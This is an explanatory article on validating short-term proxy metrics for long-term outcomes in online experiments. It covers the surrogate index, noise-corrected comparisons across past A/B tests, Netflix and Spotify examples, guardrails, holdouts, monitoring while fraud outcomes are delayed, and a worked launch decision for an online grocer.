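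*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who considered this problem very hard to remove. Adjusting for known differences between users may not be enough. Researchers compared the effects measured in the 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora with estimates from several methods that make such adjustments. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

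### Comparing experiments instead

A better test uses past A/B tests. The company plots each one's effect on saves against its later effect on subscriptions. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people with free time, so free time can't create a large difference. If the changes that raised saves most also raised subscriptions most, saves have been a useful proxy for that kind of change.

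But the two groups have only about the same share of people with free time. If the group with the new version happens to get slightly more of them, both saves and subscriptions will look higher. Over many tests, these chance differences make the effects on saves and subscriptions look related even if none of the changes did anything.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with 1,500 simulated tests. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.2. The sampling noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects should therefore have a correlation of

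(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53

A company that relied on the raw figure would greatly overrate the proxy. The problem also occurs outside simulations, since Tripuraneni and colleagues found noise correlations of about 0.6 for many proxies in a real recommendation system.

The company can estimate the noise from the differences between users within each test and then subtract it. In the example, the measured covariance is 1.6 and the noise accounts for 1.4 of it, which leaves 0.2. The measured variance is 3 and the noise accounts for 2, which leaves 1. The corrected correlation is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, the true value.

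Sigerson and colleagues describe another remedy: randomly splitting the users in each test into two halves, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other. Both halves saw the same change, but chance differences in one are unrelated to those in the other. The company can also run placebo tests by shuffling users between the groups after the test. Shuffling removes any real effect, so any relationship that remains comes from noise.

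### The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

A proxy can be closely related to the outcome and still be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure a proxy's quality by the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, noise is the sampling variance of the proxy's measured effect, and signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments. Noise shrinks in proportion to the number of users. In this invented example, the better proxy changes as the experiment grows:

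| | Saved songs | Visits in week four |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise / signal with 1 million users | 0.25 | 8 |
| Quality with 1 million users | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Quality with 20 million users | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues evaluated a weighted combination of three metrics on 307 real A/B tests, with weights that depended on each test's size. On tests left out of the fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an older method with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single metric.

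These numbers are modest. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy's measured effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. For a quality of 0.30, that is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 60% covers every test, probably including many with effects too small to matter. The method also assumes that the next experiment will resemble the earlier ones.

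Sometimes a company can measure the outcome during the experiment, but too imprecisely to rely on it alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes using a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and on the outcome. In 15 tests at Netflix that used clicks as a proxy for plays, about 60% of the versions tested had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The best weight on plays was zero in tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 48% with 5 million, and about 90% with 25 million.

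Chou estimates that deciding by clicks alone would have worked better than deciding by plays alone at every experiment size in the data. But if a change raises clicks without changing plays, a larger experiment only makes the company more certain that clicks rose. In Chou's simulations, larger experiments therefore led to more mistaken launches when the decision used only the proxy, except when the proxy and the outcome were perfectly aligned.

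### The surrogate index

The surrogate index combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed the method, which has three steps:

1. Take past users whose long-term outcome Y is known, and train a model to predict Y from their short-term measures S and background characteristics X.
2. In the new experiment, use the model to predict Y for everyone in both groups.
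3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose the music service's old records give this model, where D is the number of days a person visits in the first two weeks and L is the number of songs they save:

predicted days of use in month six = 2 + 1.2D + 0.1L

In a new experiment, the control group averages 8 days and 10 saved songs, so its predicted outcome is 12.6 days. The treatment group averages 8.2 days and 12 saved songs, so its predicted outcome is 13.04 days. The estimated long-term effect is the difference, 0.44 days.

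Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job training experiment in California. With data from the first six quarters, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for all nine years of data.

*The Surrogate Index* depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. One is that only chance and known characteristics determine who gets the treatment in the experiment. A software bug that puts most new users in the same group would violate this assumption.

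The surrogacy assumption is more demanding. For people with the same S and X, knowing who got the treatment must not help to predict Y:

P(Y | S, X, treatment) = P(Y | S, X)

This assumption fails if the treatment affects the outcome in any way other than through S, as the heart drugs presumably did. A permanent change to a website probably does so too, because it keeps affecting people after the two weeks of measurement. The assumption can also fail when S and Y share a hidden cause, such as free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the index then overestimates long-term effects, even if the treatment works entirely through S.

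In the music example, 0.2 of the 0.44 days comes from the two extra saved songs. If people with more free time save more songs, and saving has no effect of its own, the true gain is 0.24 days.

The last assumption, comparability, is that the same S and X predict the same Y in the old records and the new experiment. It could fail if a new competitor makes it easier for satisfied users to leave. A short experiment may also include mostly very active users, whose behaviour is a poor predictor of how people who visit once a month behave.

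The index's margin of error does not account for any of these failures, so an estimate can be far off even when its interval is narrow. Checking for this requires waiting for some real outcomes and comparing the estimates with them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made this comparison using 18 months of revenue, and after the first month the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual figures. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone, without the model, did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

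### Two hundred Netflix experiments

In the largest published check of this kind, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14 days, then compared the effects estimated from those predictions with the effects measured at day 63.

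The two methods agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that a proxy can work, but most changes had no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "not significant" would have been right about 79% of the time.

The 95% agreement is also slightly inconsistent with the other figures. Zhang and colleagues report that about 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the index's results were not significant. Those shares differ by about 7.5 percentage points, so the two could have agreed on at most about 92.5% of results.

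The results for launches are more informative. For every 100 versions that Netflix would have launched after 63 days because they had a significant positive effect, it would have launched 65 after two weeks using the index, plus about 17 others. None of the versions chosen using the index had a significant negative effect at day 63, so the mistakes were mostly missed opportunities.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed launches. Two-week tests take less than a quarter of the time that longer tests do, so running more of them would probably be worthwhile if experiments are cheap and the company has enough ideas to test.

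Some of the agreement is built in, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Two months is also short for a long-term outcome, so a change that gradually frustrated subscribers over a year could have passed both tests.

A proxy can also agree well with the outcome on average but fail for some groups. If a change helps regular viewers but drives away new ones, the overall result may look fine. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method that scores an existing proxy's reliability and looks for groups in which it fails.

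### How often the long-term effect reverses

The experts at the 2026 workshop thought a short-term gain rarely becomes a long-term loss, or the reverse. Researchers at Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and could not find one. The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. At Pinterest, notification badges first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

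The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the short-term version of the outcome itself. For example, visits over two weeks are a reasonable guide to visits over six months. This proxy works less well for new products and for rare events such as holiday bookings.

The reported reversals between short-term and long-term effects came mostly from a few kinds of change, including aggressive charging in games and changes to the signals of content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others and were more active by most other measures. After two years, they were less active. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. If either company had used only activity after a few weeks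 to decide, it would have chosen the wrong version.

The consensus relies partly on private experience, and the experiments behind it are not a random sample. Companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially if they are harmful, and to reserve long tests for their most important changes, so they know less about how well their proxies predict serious harm.

### When a team aims at the proxy

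A proxy can pass all these checks and then fail because people start to design for it. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg gives an example from Spotify, where liking a song can indicate that someone intends to come back to it. A better recommendation algorithm should raise likes because people find more music they enjoy. A larger or animated like button also raises likes, but without changing the music.

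Schultzberg says he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and find months later that the long-term metric had barely changed. He doesn't give the data, and he works for Spotify, which sells experimentation software. But his account fits a case raised at the workshop. Suppose past experiments show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it could then no longer rely on those experiments to predict activity on day 60.

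Targeting the proxy would work if likes themselves made people stay, and if the thousandth like helped as much as the tenth. Companies can rarely verify this. People nudged into liking songs they don't much care for might even leave sooner, because those songs fill up their libraries.

Schultzberg recommends using several dissimilar proxies, since it is harder to inflate all of them at once. He also warns about models that predict a customer's lifetime value. If such a model gives likes a large weight, a bigger button that raises likes by 15% will also raise the prediction, and people who don't know the formula will think customers have become more valuable.

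### Guardrails, holdouts and random checks

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much the proxy improves. A delivery company testing shorter routes might use failed deliveries, drivers' finishing times and injuries as guardrails. Guardrails cover only the harms somebody thought to list, and they need enough data to detect those harms. If 2% of deliveries normally fail and the test compares two groups of 1,000 parcels, a rise to 3% in the group with shorter routes could easily be due to chance.

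A holdout is a random group of users who keep the old version after everybody else gets the new one. Spotify often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks, which lets it measure outcomes such as how many people still use the service after six weeks. Some companies have kept holdouts for more than a year.

The main drawbacks of a holdout are that engineers must maintain two versions and the held-back users miss the benefits of the new one. If the company keeps adding features to the new version, the holdout measures only their combined effect. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that a company can learn a lot from just a few.

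Random checks are useful when a company can pay to find out the true outcome. A delivery company could call 300 randomly chosen customers each month and ask whether their parcel arrived undamaged and on time. If it waited for complaints instead, it would hear mostly from people with the time and inclination to complain. The calls would soon reveal a common problem but could miss a rare one. Even if all 300 customers report no problem, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

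### Monitoring while outcomes are delayed

A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer reads their statement weeks later. Until then, it can monitor the payments and its fraud model's scores, but not how often the model is wrong. Solozobov calls this interval the blind period and distinguishes two changes that could happen during it (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

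In the first case, the payments change, for instance because more people start paying by phone. The bank can detect this without knowing which payments were fraudulent, though the change may be harmless. In the second case, the payments look the same as before, but the probability that a given kind of payment is fraudulent has changed. Fraudsters might learn to imitate ordinary grocery shopping, making a €60 supermarket payment more likely to be fraud. If X is what the bank records about a payment and Y is whether it is fraudulent, P(X) changes in the first case and only P(Y | X) changes in the second.

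Solozobov added artificial changes of both kinds to a public set of about 590,000 transactions and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring detected the first kind every time, including when both kinds happened together, but never detected the second kind alone. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because without outcomes the data contain no trace of the second kind.

Solozobov also scores how adequate a bank's evidence is, from 0 to 1:

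score = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with known outcomes, F is how recent those outcomes are, R is how reliable the evidence is, and P is how well it represents current payments. A reduces the total when C or R is too low. After 60 days without new outcomes, the score was 0.418 when nothing had changed and 0.242 when the meaning of the payments had changed. Solozobov treats any score under 0.5 as inadequate, so the score was too low after 60 days even when nothing had changed. The weights and thresholds are one researcher's choices, and a bank would have to set its own.

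The formula doesn't remove the blind spot, because R can't be observed without outcomes either. But a bank can get some outcomes sooner, for example by phoning a random sample of customers about yesterday's payments.

### High agreement can hide large losses

Delivery and retail companies often compare plans with a quick calculation before simulating them in full. In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested one such calculation on public sales data, including Walmart's. The quick calculation scored each ordering policy one period at a time and ignored unfilled orders and deliveries already on their way. The full simulation tracked stock, orders and shortages throughout the test.

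The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.949, but they picked the same best policy for only 55.0% of the products or departments. The quick method's choice still cost the same as the best one in 79.5% of cases. In the remaining fifth, some of the losses were large. The worst tenth of these choices for Walmart each cost at least 41,569 units more than the best policy. By comparison, the main improvement that Xu and colleagues tested saved an average of about 35,000 units per Walmart series, with a wide margin of error.

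A rank correlation between a proxy and the outcome doesn't show how much a wrong choice costs, because it ignores the size of the differences. Suppose the proxy ranks five plans from cheapest to most expensive as A, B, C, D, E, and the true order is B, A, C, D, E. The Spearman correlation is 0.9 whether A costs €1 more than B or €40,000 more. A company should therefore also calculate the regret, which is the cost of the plan it chose minus the cost of the best plan, and look at the worst cases as well as the average.

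The quick method also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, since it used the actual demand from the test period. Xu and colleagues conclude that it can help decide which plans to examine first but isn't enough to approve one. Similarly, Li and colleagues use Meta's engagement predictions to choose which versions of the assistant to A/B test, but decide launches by the test results.

Xu and colleagues also found that a new planner that looked several periods ahead reduced costs when deliveries took a long time to arrive, but raised them by 7.6% in one dataset when capacity was tight. They recommend using the new planner only where it helped, keeping the old one elsewhere, and deciding in advance which results would make the company switch back.

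### Costs and limits

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing effects across experiments | Many past experiments with known outcomes | Changes unlike the earlier ones |
| Surrogate index | Old records that include the long-term outcome | Hidden common causes, and effects that bypass the short-term measures |
| Guardrail metrics | More measurement and larger experiments | Harms nobody listed |
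| Holdout | Months of keeping some people on the old version | Which of several changes made the difference |
| Random checks | Staff time for every case | Rare failures |
| Monitoring the inputs | False alarms from harmless changes | Changes that leave the inputs looking the same |
| Worst-case regret | Full evaluation of many cases | Losses in conditions that the cases don't include |

### Deciding whether to act on a proxy

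Suppose an online grocer tests a new way of ranking its products, and after two weeks customers are placing more repeat orders. The grocer wants higher yearly profit. It has followed 60 earlier ranking changes that raised repeat orders by a similar amount. Of these, 48 increased yearly profit by an average of €100,000, 10 made no difference and 2 reduced it.

The expected gain from launching is 48/60 × €100,000 = €80,000 in the first year. The expected loss is 2/60 of whatever a harmful change would cost. The grocer could launch to everyone, launch with a 10% holdout that would reveal any harm after three months, or run a small test for six months and launch only if profit rises. The table gives the expected profit in the first year, leaving out the cost of running the tests:

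| | A harmful change would cost €600,000 a year | A harmful change would cost €6 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone | €60,000 | −€120,000 |
| Launch with a holdout | €73,500 | €33,000 |
| Wait six months | €40,000 | €40,000 |

The proxy is good enough for the grocer to act on if the possible harm is moderate, and the grocer should then launch with a holdout. Waiting is better if the possible harm is ten times as large, even though the proxy's record is the same.

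The grocer should also check how much the result depends on the two harmful cases. With only 2 in 60, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 11%. At that rate, launching with a holdout would still earn about €63,000 in the first column but lose about €70,000 in the second.

This holds only if the new ranking resembles the earlier 60. If the team had raised repeat orders by automatically putting last week's shopping into every customer's basket, the old results would be little help in predicting what happens next, and the grocer would have to wait for the profit figures.
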